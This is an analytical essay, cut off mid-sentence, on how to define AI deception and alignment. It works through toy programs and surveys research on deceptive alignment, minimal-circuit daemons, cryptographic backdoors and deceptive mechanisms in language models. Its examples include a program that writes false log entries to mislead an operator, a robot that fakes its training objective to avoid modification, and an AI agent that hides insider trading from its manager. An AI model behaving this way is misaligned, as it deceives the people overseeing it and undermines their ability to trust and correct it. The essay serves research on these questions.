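# Whether a model's deceptiveness depends only on its outputs or also on the side effects of running it

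## What a program computes, how it computes it and what else running it does

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written instructions. Researchers in AI safety describe some models as deceptive, some as aligned (roughly, pursuing what their designers want) and some as agents (roughly, systems that act towards goals), but they disagree about what these words mean. Part of the disagreement is about what should determine whether a word applies: the answers a model gives, how it arrives at them, or what else happens when a computer runs it.

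Suppose two models return the same answer to every possible question, but running one of them also leaves a false entry in a log, a file in which the computer records what it has done. The operator reads the entry and believes it. It is natural to say that this model has deceived the operator. But if deceptiveness depends only on a model's answers, either both models are deceptive or neither is. Someone might reply that the log was never part of the model's job, and that the false entry is a fault in the machine, like a clock that runs slow. Whether this is right seems to depend on why the entry is false, which nobody can find out from the answers or the log.

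### Three descriptions of a running model

A model's input-output function is the mapping from each input to the answer the model gives, whatever happens inside it. For a program that takes a whole number from 0 to 3 and returns the remainder on division by 2, the function is a list of four pairs: 0 goes to 0, 1 to 1, 2 to 0 and 3 to 1. (Where a model picks its answers partly at random, as chatbots usually do, the mapping goes from each input to a probability for every possible answer.)

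Many different computations produce that list. A program can divide by 2 and keep the remainder, write the number in binary and return the last digit, or look up the right answer in a table of all four. These programs differ in their internal computation, the steps that lead from input to answer. Some AI safety terms already refer to these steps. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They add that this is a property of the algorithm, not of the input-output behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle very reliably but does no searching itself, since its designer did the searching.

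People can care about a program's internal computation even when it doesn't affect the output. *Functional Side Effects*, a forum post on decision theory, describes two programs that each simulate a person for an hour and then output 0. One tortures the simulated person, while the other tries to give them what they value. Anyone who thinks a simulated person can suffer will care which program runs, even if they never learn which one did. The post calls this difference a side effect. Commenters objected that the term already has another meaning in programming, and the author conceded the point.

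Side effects in the ordinary sense are separate from the steps of a calculation. A side effect is any change that running a model makes to the host or the world other than through the intended output channel. The host is the hardware and software on which the model runs, and the intended output channel is the one route by which the designers mean the model to affect anything, such as the text it returns. Running a model warms the chips, takes time, may delay other programs, changes what is in memory and may alter files. Hardly anyone needs to know about most of these effects, but an operator who relies on a log needs to know how running the model affects it.

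Programmers use "side effect" slightly differently. Peyton Jones (2001) remarks in *Tackling the Awkward Squad* that the purpose of running a program is always to cause some side effect, such as a changed file, new pixels on a screen or a message sent. By that usage, a chatbot's reply is a side effect once it appears on the screen. For questions about deception, it is more useful to treat a reply sent through the intended channel as the answer and to keep "side effect" for the program's other effects.

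### Pure functions and the machines that run them

In programming, a pure function is code that behaves like a mathematical function. *The Sharp Bits*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library JAX, defines it as a function that receives all its data through its parameters, outputs all its results through its return value, and always gives the same result for the same inputs. A routine that reads the time of day is not pure, because the time is an input that doesn't come through its parameters. A routine that adds a line to a file is not pure either, because it has an effect outside its return value.

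Such functions are attractive because a programmer can reason about them without knowing what else the software is doing. *Why Functional Programming Matters* (Hughes, 1984) gives the rule that calling a function can have no effect except to compute its result. The order of the calls therefore makes no difference, and a programmer can replace any call with its value. A four-line table could replace the remainder program, and the rest of the software would run as before.

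That freedom to substitute holds inside the software, but a pure function still runs on a machine and can affect it. FP Complete's *pure functional programming* (2017), a series by a software company, notes that pure code can use a great deal of memory, run for a long time, or loop forever. The machine may also get hotter. The series still counts such code as pure because it uses "effect" only for something observable from within the program while it runs, and a pure function cannot observe its own memory use or running time. An operator could measure the running time with a stopwatch or the heat with a thermometer. Purity rules out only effects that other parts of the program could detect, so it is a weaker guarantee than it sounds when the concern is that a person will come to believe something false.

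A machine that discards its inputs must have some physical effect. The answer 1 could come from an input of 1 or 3, so a computer that returns the remainder and wipes the input destroys one bit of information. By Landauer's principle, this must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, and real chips release vastly more.

A description of code as a pure function can also be incomplete without any warning, and JAX's *Just-in-time compilation* gives an example much like the case of the log. The example function calculates a base-2 logarithm and also appends its input to a list stored elsewhere. To speed the function up, JAX runs it once with a placeholder input, records the mathematical operations, and compiles that record for later calls. The record contains two logarithms and a division, but not the append. According to the manual, this is intended because JAX is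 meant for pure functions, but JAX often cannot detect that a function has side effects. The record fully describes how the function calculates its output, but anyone who relied on it to find out what happens to the list would wrongly conclude that the list doesn't change.

A program's side effects can be included in the function it computes. Peyton Jones models an action as a function that takes the state of the entire world and returns a result and a new state of the world. Similarly, a model and its host can be described by an extended function that maps an input and a host state to an answer and a new host state, so that side effects count as outputs.

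### Five example programs

The table uses five small programs to show the possible differences separately. Each takes 0, 1, 2 or 3 as input and should return the remainder when that number is divided by 2. The testers try only 0, 1 and 2. Each run adds one line to the host's log. The line is true if it reads "ran" and false if it reads "idle", which will make an operator who sees it think the machine did nothing. In the last two columns, programs with the same letter have the same function.

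| Program | What happens in a run | Answers to 0, 1, 2, 3 | Log line | Input-output function | Extended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computes the remainder | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ran | f | F |
| B | Computes the remainder on 0, 1 and 2; answers wrongly on 3, which nobody tests | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ran | g | G |
| C | First works out whether a wrong answer would serve another aim, finds that it would not, and then gives the remainder | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ran | f | F |
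| D | Computes the remainder; also contains steps that make the log false because that misleads the operator | 0, 1, 0, 1 | idle | f | H |
| E | Computes the remainder; a bug that nothing selected for makes the log false | 0, 1, 0, 1 | idle | f | H |

A, C, D and E share one input-output function, f, but they have two different extended functions. If n is the input and L is the log before the run, the extended function of A and C takes (n, L) to (n mod 2, L + "ran"), where n mod 2 is the remainder when n is divided by 2. The extended function of D and E takes (n, L) to (n mod 2, L + "idle"). B has the same effect on the log as A and gives the same output on every input that the testers try, but it gives a different output on the input 3.

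The match between A and C depends on what the host state includes, which in the table is only the log. C does more work than A, so it probably takes a little more time and energy. If the host state also included time or energy use, the two programs would have different extended functions.

B looks contrived because it has only four inputs and testers could easily have tried the one they left out, but no tester could try every input to a program with a realistic number of them. A comment under Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) describes a model that performs perfectly on any training data its developers could generate but becomes destructive when given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Nobody knew the factors, so nobody could have put them in a test.

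C gives the right answer on all four possible inputs, but unlike A's, its answers depend on the result of a calculation about something else. Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) raises the worry behind this example, that a search for good predictors may find one that predicts well only because good predictors survive, and that would stop doing so under other conditions. Hubinger and colleagues call a related case deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective behaves as if aligned so that training will select it.

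The contrast between D and E depends on the word "because", which can mean two things. D might calculate what the operator will believe on reading "idle" and write the line for that reason. Or D might calculate nothing about the operator's beliefs, and have the steps it does because a selection process favoured earlier versions whose logs misled the operator. On this second reading, D and E could have identical instructions and differ only in their history, which none of the three descriptions of a running model includes.

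A definition of deception, alignment or agency could depend on any of these differences. If it depends only on the input-output function, it separates B from the other programs but treats D the same as A, even though D's operator holds a false belief and A's does not. If it depends on the extended function, it separates D from A but must treat D and E alike, and many people would hesitate to call a program deceptive because of a bug. If it also considers the internal computation, it can distinguish A from C, but a program could then be faulted even though it has never given a wrong answer or left a false record. It is not obvious that all three terms should be defined in the same way.

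### Why training raises the question

An investigator studying a hand-written program could read the source code or ask the programmer what the steps were for. A trained model offers little of that help, because developers do not set its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, by hand. As Hubinger and colleagues describe it, developers specify an objective and a learning algorithm searches for parameters that do well on it. In predictive training, as Steve Byrnes summarises it in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), the model predicts something, the training process compares the prediction with what actually happened, and gradient descent or a similar method improves the model. The comparison gives a number, the loss, which is larger the worse the output. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves every parameter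 a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the old parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of its rates of change and η for the step size. The process repeats over many examples. The internal computation affects which way the parameters move, because a parameter influences the output only through the intermediate steps, but the loss scores only the output.

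Suppose that the training score depends only on the answers to 0, 1 and 2, not on the log. Then all five programs get a perfect score. A developer who knows only that a model has a perfect score cannot tell which of the five it resembles.

Although the five programs score equally well, training may be more likely to produce some of them than others. C, for instance, spends time on a calculation that never changes its answer, so a strong preference for fast programs might rule it out. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* examines a similar idea and argues that it fails in general. For some sets of tasks, the fastest program may be one that runs its own learning procedure, and the model that procedure finds need not be fast or safe. One commenter was unconvinced, arguing that the fastest program would have the right policy built in and would not need to learn it.

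## Definitions that use only inputs and outputs

The argument about fast programs goes back to *Open question*, in which Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which turns one or two binary digits into a single digit, and its size is the number of gates. A daemon is a program that has its own aim and solves the problem only because doing so serves that aim. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon. If a daemon keeps working out whether it should predict well, and keeps concluding that it should, then a circuit that skips this step and just predicts well would do the same job with fewer gates, and could never conclude that it shouldn't predict well.

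Program C is roughly this kind of daemon, and removing its calculation about the other aim leaves program A. Program B is also larger than A, at least in this tiny case. In binary, the numbers 0 to 3 are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the remainder on division by 2 is the last digit. A wire that copies the last digit to the output therefore computes the same function as A with no gates. B has to combine both digits to treat 11 differently from 01, which takes at least one gate. The smallest circuit that passes the tests on 0, 1 and 2 is therefore the wire, which is also right on 3.

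It is unclear whether anything similar holds for hard problems, partly because a proof needs an exact definition of a daemon. One commenter tried defining a daemon as a circuit that shows more optimisation than the problem requires, but then found a counterexample. Suppose the problem is to predict a powerful agent whose choice is replaced by a random one 5% of the time. The smallest circuit that predicts well won't memorise the random choices. It will output the choice the agent would have made undisturbed, so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the disturbed agent does. The circuit is therefore a daemon under the proposed definition, although it is only a small and accurate predictor.

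Looking for an agent inside the circuit also has problems. Another commenter imagined a circuit that simulates any computer program it is given. If that program simulates a person, the circuit's computation includes someone with goals, but only because the problem required it. Christiano expected to have to restrict the question to "generic" problems with no agents built into them. He did not expect anyone to find a clean definition of containing a daemon and then prove a theorem about it.

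The commenter with the noisy agent wanted daemons to show up in the output because they seemed easier to define from input-output behaviour alone. The discussion under *Open question* defines a problem by a probability distribution over inputs and a score for every pair of input and output, and a circuit solves the problem if its expected score is at least zero. Everything in this setup except the circuit's size concerns inputs and outputs. A definition of "daemon" in the same terms could be used directly in a theorem, whereas "has an aim" or "runs a search" would first need a definition of its own. Christiano also raised the difficulty that a daemon's workings might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could separate them from the rest of the circuit. An output-based definition avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to find the daemon's parts.

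### Deception as a property of a policy

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger defines deception using only inputs and outputs. He begins with deceptive alignment, which depends on why a model behaves well, but then says the real concern is the more general problem of deceptive behaviour, in which a model generalises so badly outside its training that it fails in a malign way. His formal argument uses this broader notion, which does not depend on the model's reasons.

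Hubinger represents each task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices one after another. It has five parts (the letters A and C in what follows have nothing to do with the example programs):

- X, the set of states that the task can be in;
- A, the set of actions;
- p(x), the probability that the task starts in state x;
- P(x′ | x, a), the probability that the next state is x′ if the present state is x and the action is a;
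- r(a | x), the reward for taking action a in state x.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a function π: X → A that assigns an action to each state. Its value on a task T, written V_T(π), is its expected total reward.

Deception then enters as a predicate, a function that returns true or false:

C: (X → A) × X → {true, false}

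The predicate C takes a policy π and a state x. A policy counts as deceptive if C(π, x) is true for at least one state. Hubinger describes C as a test for deceptive behaviour but does not say which policies make it true.

If the smallest circuit with a good enough average score on some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the theorem implies that there is a single task whose smallest good circuit is deceptive. This matters because Christiano's hope concerned any particular problem, so a counterexample spread over many tasks might not seem to refute it.

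Two small tasks illustrate the reasoning. In the number task, the state is a number from 0 to 3, written as two binary digits, and the right answer is the remainder when that number is divided by 2. In the alarm task, the first digit of the state is 1 if a door is open, and the second is 1 if a warning light is green. The answer 1 means "all clear" and is right only if the door is shut and the light is green. The circuit also receives a third digit that identifies the task. Each task starts in one of its four states with equal probability and ends after one answer, with a reward of 1 if the answer is right.

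A wire that copies the second digit is right in all four states of the number task and in three of the four states of the alarm task, so its average score is 7/8. If the required average is 0.85, the wire is the smallest circuit that reaches it, because it has no gates and no other circuit without gates scores above 5/8. But when the light is green and the door is open, the wire falsely reports "all clear". Let C be true of a policy in exactly those alarm states where its report is false. Then the smallest circuit for this pair of tasks is deceptive in one state.

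If we merge the tasks into a single task with eight equally likely starting states, the wire again scores 7/8. Every other circuit also scores what it averaged before, so the wire is still the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85, and it still gives the false report.

The general construction does the same for any finite set of tasks. The merged task, T*, contains all the states of all the tasks, labelled so that no two tasks share one. In each state the actions and rewards are those of the task it came from. The starting probability of a state is its old probability divided by the number of tasks, k, and there is no chance of moving from one task's states to another's. It follows that

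V_T*(π) = (1/k) × (the sum of V_T(π) over the k tasks).

The right-hand side is the policy's average score over the set. A circuit therefore reaches the required score on T* exactly when its average over the separate tasks reaches that score, so the same circuit is the smallest to meet either requirement. If C is true of that circuit at some state of some task, the circuit is deceptive on T*, because T* includes that state.

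### What the predicate takes as input

C's first input is a function from states to actions. Two programs with the same function give C the same input, so C has to classify them the same way, however they reach their answers. The post's text describes a circuit that searches for a policy, finds a deceptive one and runs it, but the search and the finding are internal steps that the notation does not pass to C.

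The formalism also cannot represent side effects. If programs A and D give the same answer in the same state, P assigns the same probabilities to what comes next. If the state included the host's log, P would give the wrong probabilities for one of the programs, because running A adds "ran" to the log and running D adds "idle". The formalism can represent this difference only if the action includes the log line, and then the line is no longer a side effect.

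A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* pointed out that the proof uses no property of C, so deleting the few sentences that contain the word "deceptive" would leave a theorem about any predicate. The example above relies on this when it uses "gives a false report about a door" as a crude stand-in for deception. The commenter also noted that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, and that the converse is trivial because a single task is already a set of tasks. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than the post had made it, but defended the details about search as a reason to think the result's assumptions would hold for deception.

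C can be any predicate on functions. The post does not discuss whether C could instead depend on the circuit itself, gate by gate, but the reduction seems to work in that case too. Its central step is that the smallest circuit for the set and the smallest circuit for the merged task are the same circuit, so they share every property, including what happens inside them. If two different circuits tie for smallest, one might contain a scheme that the other lacks. But tied circuits can also compute different functions, so the original version has the same gap. In both versions, the fix is to refer to the whole set of smallest circuits, which the merger leaves unchanged. The input-output definition therefore made the theorem easier to state, but the proof did not depend on it.

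The proof does depend on its premise, that for some set of tasks the smallest circuit ends up deceptive on one of them. Hubinger supports this premise with the argument about learning procedures from the previous section. One objection is that a circuit could have the right answers built in. Hubinger replies that a table of answers grows with every problem added, while a learning procedure stays about the same size, so with enough problems the learning procedure is smaller. Rough numbers support this. A table for inputs of 40 binary digits needs about a trillion entries. A circuit can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, with roughly t² gates, so a search that takes 64,000 steps would need only about four billion gates. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) concludes that one should expect the smallest circuits to contain sophisticated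 algorithms wherever such algorithms exist. Neither argument shows that any of these algorithms would be deceptive, and Hubinger warns in a footnote that the example does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

Under an input-output definition, whether a model searches for its answers or stores them matters less than the debate suggests. A lookup table that holds every answer a scheming agent would give computes the same function as the agent, so the definition must count both as deceptive or neither.

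### Measurable stand-ins

Demski wanted formal arguments that training will not produce a malign mesa-optimizer, a trained model that is itself an optimizer and has a harmful objective. He thought the definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues was too vague for this, because nobody had said exactly what counts as an internal search. He proposed several operational definitions, which replace the original concept with something easier to state and measure. He applied them to only one of three areas of concern, models that perform well in training and then competently pursue unwanted goals after deployment. He called this a treacherous turn, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

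He judges such a stand-in by whether it is "tight". A tight definition may include too much, but it leaves out nothing dangerous, so ruling out everything it covers also rules out the feared behaviour.

The simplest candidate is generalisation accuracy, meaning how often a model is right on inputs outside its training data. It does not distinguish a treacherous turn from an ordinary mistake. Demski considers it tight, because a strong enough guarantee against errors would also exclude deliberate ones. Another advantage is that machine learning already has theory about generalisation.

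This definition counts errors without regard to when they happen, so a guarantee that errors are very rare still allows one at a very important moment. Demski's second candidate therefore weights each error by its importance. Suppose that the input 3 turns up once in a million runs. Program B's error rate is then 0.000001. But if a wrong answer on 3 does two million times as much harm as any other wrong answer, B's weighted error is 2, about twice that of a program that gets only 3 right. The weights are hard to know. In the discussion under his post, Demski accepted that even a measure of expected harm is an average over some assumed distribution of situations, and that a model could do well on that average and still be catastrophic in the real world.

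His other two candidates concern the computation. One is significant inference during deployment. A scheming model has to do some planning, so developers might limit the network's layers or the time it can run. The other is an explicit representation of goals, on the theory that a model can't competently pursue unintended goals in new situations unless it stores them in some compact form. Demski did not claim that either is tight.

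| Operational definition | Depends on answers alone? | Tight, according to Demski? | Example programs it could fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation accuracy | Yes | Yes | B |
| Importance-weighted accuracy | Yes | Not stated | B, more heavily if 3 matters |
| Significant inference during deployment | No | Uncertain | C; also D if it works out what the operator will believe |
| Explicit representation of goals | No | Uncertain | C; also D on the same condition |

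There are good reasons to doubt that a limit on inference is tight. B needs little computation to recognise the one input on which it goes wrong. Demski argues more generally that a limit on running time loose enough to allow a long series of outputs cannot exclude humanlike intelligence, because people need roughly the same amount of processing for each new word or action however long they have been at it. And if a treacherous turn requires one large calculation, such as recovering a password from its scrambled form, a model that has to keep running anyway can spread the work over months.

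Generalisation accuracy is tight only for treacherous turns that appear in the answers. Program D has perfect accuracy on all four inputs, yet its operator still believes that the machine did nothing, so a guarantee of perfect answers would not have protected him. Demski does not claim otherwise, because he reserves models that manipulate their hardware for separate study. But the example shows that anyone who calls a definition tight needs to say what it is supposed to exclude.

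### How far testing goes

People who favour definitions based on outputs can argue that anyone can apply them by giving the model inputs and reading its outputs. This is called a black-box test because the tester needs no access to the model's internal workings.

There are about 10³⁰ possible inputs of 100 binary digits. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, so testers have to sample. If a model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it passes N randomly chosen tests is (1 − ε)^N. After a million passes and no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about three in a million. This bound is useful for inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs, but it gives almost no information about a single input that somebody, or the model itself, has reason to single out.

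Cryptography makes the problem worse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest developer could train a model for a client and hide a backdoor in it, a behaviour that the developer can later trigger with specially prepared inputs. The paper's first method works on any model and uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. In outline, the altered model checks whether its input carries a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the developer wants. The honest and altered models compute different functions, just as A and B do, but a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input on which they differ.

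A client who could read the altered model's instructions might notice the signature check. But in their second result, Goldwasser and colleagues show that for certain training methods, which build a model from randomly generated features, a developer can plant a backdoor that the client can't detect even with access to the architecture, weights and training data. The developer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. So the limits of black-box testing do not by themselves show that a definition based on internal computation would be easier to apply.

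Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern a person who plants the backdoor deliberately. They do not show that ordinary training produces anything similar. Researchers have since studied how a client could remove backdoors without first finding them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan. According to the 2026 paper's title, backdoors planted through corrupted training data are not cryptographic. If that is right, the impossibility results may not cover one of the more obvious ways to plant a backdoor.

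Developers can also keep comparing answers after deployment. In February 2021, Michael Cohen proposed a scheme that keeps a panel of candidate models, say 100, and returns an answer only if they all agree. If they don't, the system asks a person and discards the candidates that were wrong. As long as one candidate is benign and always right, no malign candidate can make the system return a false answer. If A and B were on the panel, they would agree until a 3 came up. A person would then give the right answer, and the system would discard B. Demski objects that malign candidates would still control when the system asks for help, and could choose a moment when the request itself does damage. He considers this nearly fatal to the scheme. Cohen replied that each malign candidate gets only one such moment before the system discards it, and that he could not see even a billion well-timed requests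 leading to human extinction. The system would never discard program D, because D never gives a wrong answer.

Any procedure that uses only the answers of A, C, D and E must give the same result for all four, because they share one function. This holds whichever questions the tester chooses and however long the test runs. A tester who timed the programs might notice that C is slower than A, and one who opened the log would find D's false entry, but both would be using information other than the answers.

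Testability is therefore a weaker argument for these definitions than it first appears. A word's meaning is separate from how people find out whether it applies. Whether B is wrong on 3 depends only on its function, but the easiest way to find out may be to read B's instructions and notice the exception. A stronger argument is that under these definitions, whether a model counts as deceptive can't depend on how somebody wrote the program. If two models always give the same answers, and affect things only through those answers, then it makes no difference to anyone outside which one is running.

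That second condition fails for D and E, which also write to the log. A definition that uses only inputs and outputs can still single out B because B gives a wrong answer on 3, but the function is the same whether that answer is deliberate or a mistake. Under such a definition, A, C, D and E must all be deceptive or all be innocent. Nobody would call A deceptive for computing a remainder, so C must be innocent despite its other aim, E despite its bug, and D even though its steps that falsify the log are there because they mislead the operator.

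## Definitions that use the model's reasons

Program C gives the right answer to every input, but each time it first checks whether a wrong answer would serve its other aim. A definition based only on inputs and outputs can't take that check into account. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally, so a bottle cap doesn't qualify, no matter how well it keeps water in the bottle.

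They also distinguish two objectives that a trained model might have. The behavioural objective is the one its behaviour appears to optimise, or more exactly, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from the model's choices to a goal that would explain them. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the model's own search uses to choose between outputs. Anything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap, but only a system that searches has a mesa-objective.

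Programs A and C have the same behavioural objective on the inputs 0 to 3 because they behave identically on them. A just computes a remainder, but C also has a mesa-objective, because it compares a right answer with a wrong one and picks whichever serves its other aim better.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Deceptive alignment depends on the mesa-objective. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer can be deceptively aligned only if it meets three conditions:

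- It has an objective that extends across parameter updates, so it has something to lose if training changes it.
- It can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it has some idea what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does itself.

Their example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching the left corner, but its own objective is to reach the right corner as often as possible. It will make five runs, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes right on the first run, training replaces its objective, so it goes right only once. If it goes left on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go right on the other three. A robot that knows all this will go left during training, just as a robot that wanted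 to reach the left corner would.

The conditions concern what the model wants, knows and expects, and a model can meet them without ever misbehaving. Suppose C wants to give wrong answers in the long run, knows that training would modify it if it gave one now, and expects training to end some day. Its only input is a number from 0 to 3, so it can't learn that training has ended, and it will give correct remainders for as long as anyone runs it. C can still be deceptively aligned, because the condition about modification concerns what the model expects, not what actually happens.

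Deceptive alignment is much narrower than deception. In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, Steve Byrnes illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI that has a real bank account and receives a reward whenever the balance goes up. If training worked well enough, the AI might learn to send emails full of deliberate lies that trick strangers into wiring it money. It could do this without knowing that it is an AI or that anyone is training it, in which case it would not be deceptively aligned. Byrnes reserves that term for an AI that deliberately makes its training look successful so that it can avoid modification or get deployed and then pursue something else.

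Byrnes cites three estimates of how likely this is: one writer puts it below 1%, Joe Carlsmith puts it at roughly 25%, and Hubinger thinks it likely. Byrnes takes no side, but he thinks there is a much simpler case for expecting powerful AIs to deceive people sometimes unless developers act to prevent it.

Both of his definitions depend on the model's internal state, because an AI deceives in his sense only if it knowingly gives someone false or misleading information. He isn't sure that flattery from chatbots such as GPT-4 qualifies, since it may be sincere. He also treats deceptive alignment as a special case of deception, which doesn't quite fit C because all of C's outputs are true. If C misleads its developers, it is because they take its correct remainders as evidence that training produced the program they wanted.

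### From deceptive outputs to deceptive mechanisms

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a machine that tosses two coins. The first toss determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. A researcher who counted deceptive-looking outputs would find a 25% rate of deceit, although nothing in the machine connects the two tosses.

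Shkolnikov defines deceit as a system misrepresenting information it has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which may come from outside the system. The paper names four mistakes researchers can make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from a misleading output.

| Mistake | Unsupported assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A later report reveals a choice or belief that the model already had | Signs that the choice existed before anyone asked about it |
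| Selection misattribution | The model favoured the answer that came out | The model's scores for the true and false answers before one is picked at random |
| Utility misattribution | The model favoured a falsehood because it would mislead someone | A preference that weakens when misleading brings no advantage |
| Emergence misattribution | The deceptive strategy is the model's own | Proof that neither the prompt nor the training data supplied it |

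Shkolnikov tested these distinctions on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, Shkolnikov prompted the model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When asked about the choice later, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice in advance, the models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. The model in an earlier study by Luo and colleagues may therefore have had no belief about its secret. That study repeatedly asked the model about the secret and interpreted its changing replies as drift in an internal belief.

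A different problem is that a language model's answer is partly random. The model scores each possible next word, and a sampling procedure then picks one. In a test about the contents of an equipment log, sampling sometimes produced a false answer even though the model had scored the true one higher. The sampler could pick the false answer in only 123 of 480 test states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one answer in five was false.

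The most direct evidence of a deceptive mechanism comes from a reconstruction of an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a trading agent that used an insider tip and then hid it from its manager. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager, Amy, already knew about the tip, because a denial couldn't fool her if she did. With the money at stake held constant, the preference for denial was higher when she did not know, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. These differences depended heavily on the wording of the question. They were 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

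None of this shows where the strategy came from. Giving the models an objective and a motive for concealment had much less effect than adding the tactic, which raised the preference for concealment by about another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Any strategy that the prompt did not supply could still have come from training. Shkolnikov therefore reads Scheurer's result as a model continuing a role that the researchers wrote. Shkolnikov also treats Hagendorff's finding that newer models do better on deception tasks as evidence of a capability, because the prompts supplied the goal. Wu and colleagues reported self-initiated deception on harmless logic questions, but Shkolnikov objects that ordinary limitations could explain the lopsided errors and that nobody showed what the model gained by deceiving.

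The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its sample of two mid-sized models is small. Its requirement about origins also seems too strong for a definition of deception. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, every mesa-objective is a product of training, so no deceptively aligned model could meet the requirement. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit does not include it, and the paper uses it in considering whether a model is an agent.

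The test with Amy suggests a way to tell program D from program E. Suppose the operator has watched the machine run and will not believe an "idle" entry in the log. If D works out what the operator will believe, it no longer has a reason to write "idle", but E will still write it because of its bug.

### Meaning well and doing no harm

Definitions of alignment divide in a similar way. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant who buys apples because he believes the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI. He calls this kind of alignment "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

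Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines an agent as impact aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. C is impact aligned, since its answers are right and its log entries are true. But it isn't intent aligned in Christiano's sense, because it isn't trying to do what the operator wants.

The two definitions also treat side effects differently. Under Christiano's, an assistant can be aligned even if it fails to foresee a bad side effect or to realise that the operator would mind it, because he defines alignment by the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. E's false log entry therefore doesn't count against E, but D's counts against D if D writes it to mislead. These judgements don't depend on whether writing to the log is an action or a by-product.

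To apply the definition of impact alignment, we have to decide what counts as an action. If only answers are actions, D and E are both impact aligned. If anything a program does to its host is an action, neither is, assuming we judge a false log entry to be bad. The definition gives no rule for choosing between these readings, and it doesn't separate D from E under either one.

Hubinger's post defines intent alignment more in terms of behaviour than Christiano does. An agent is intent aligned if the best policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned. A and C have the same behavioural objective on their four inputs, so the definition must classify them the same way. Yet the post also classes deceptive alignment as a failure of intent alignment, because the model is trying to do the wrong thing. The definition and this classification can both hold if a mesa-optimizer's behaviour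 always reveals its mesa-objective, as Hubinger expects, but C's behaviour never reveals its mesa-objective. Hubinger could reply that perfect inverse reinforcement learning has unlimited data, which would include C's behaviour on inputs other than these four.

### Whether reasons are only more behaviour

C answers correctly on every possible input, so its answers harm nobody. Someone who cares only about consequences may see no point in a definition that classifies it as deceptive.

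The reply is that we can predict from C's reasons what it would do in other circumstances. If the developers extend both programs to the numbers 0 to 7, A still gives the right answer by copying the last binary digit. C runs its check on each new number and may find one where a wrong answer would serve its other aim. If they move both programs to a host that shows the date, A does not use the date, but C may infer from it that training ended last year.

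To some extent, this reply only appeals to a larger set of behaviour. A and C compute different functions if we test more inputs or count the host's date as an input. A defender of output-based definitions can say that the inputs 0 to 3 were too small a set.

This is less of a concession if we accept the view of Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. They add that mental states are ultimately grounded in behaviour because they predict what an agent would do in situations that have not arisen. If the same is true of reasons, then C's reasons are a pattern in what C would do. They mention but don't adopt the rival view that a belief requires some internal structure that represents its content.

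Retraining is harder to describe as more behaviour of the same function, because it changes the program. Consider two tiny models that return any number unchanged. One multiplies its input by a single parameter, w = 1. The other multiplies it by two parameters, u = v = 1. They agree on every possible input. Now the developers take one step of gradient descent on a new task. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises with the overall multiplier, and η the step size. Then

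- w becomes 1 − ηg, so the first model multiplies by 1 − ηg;
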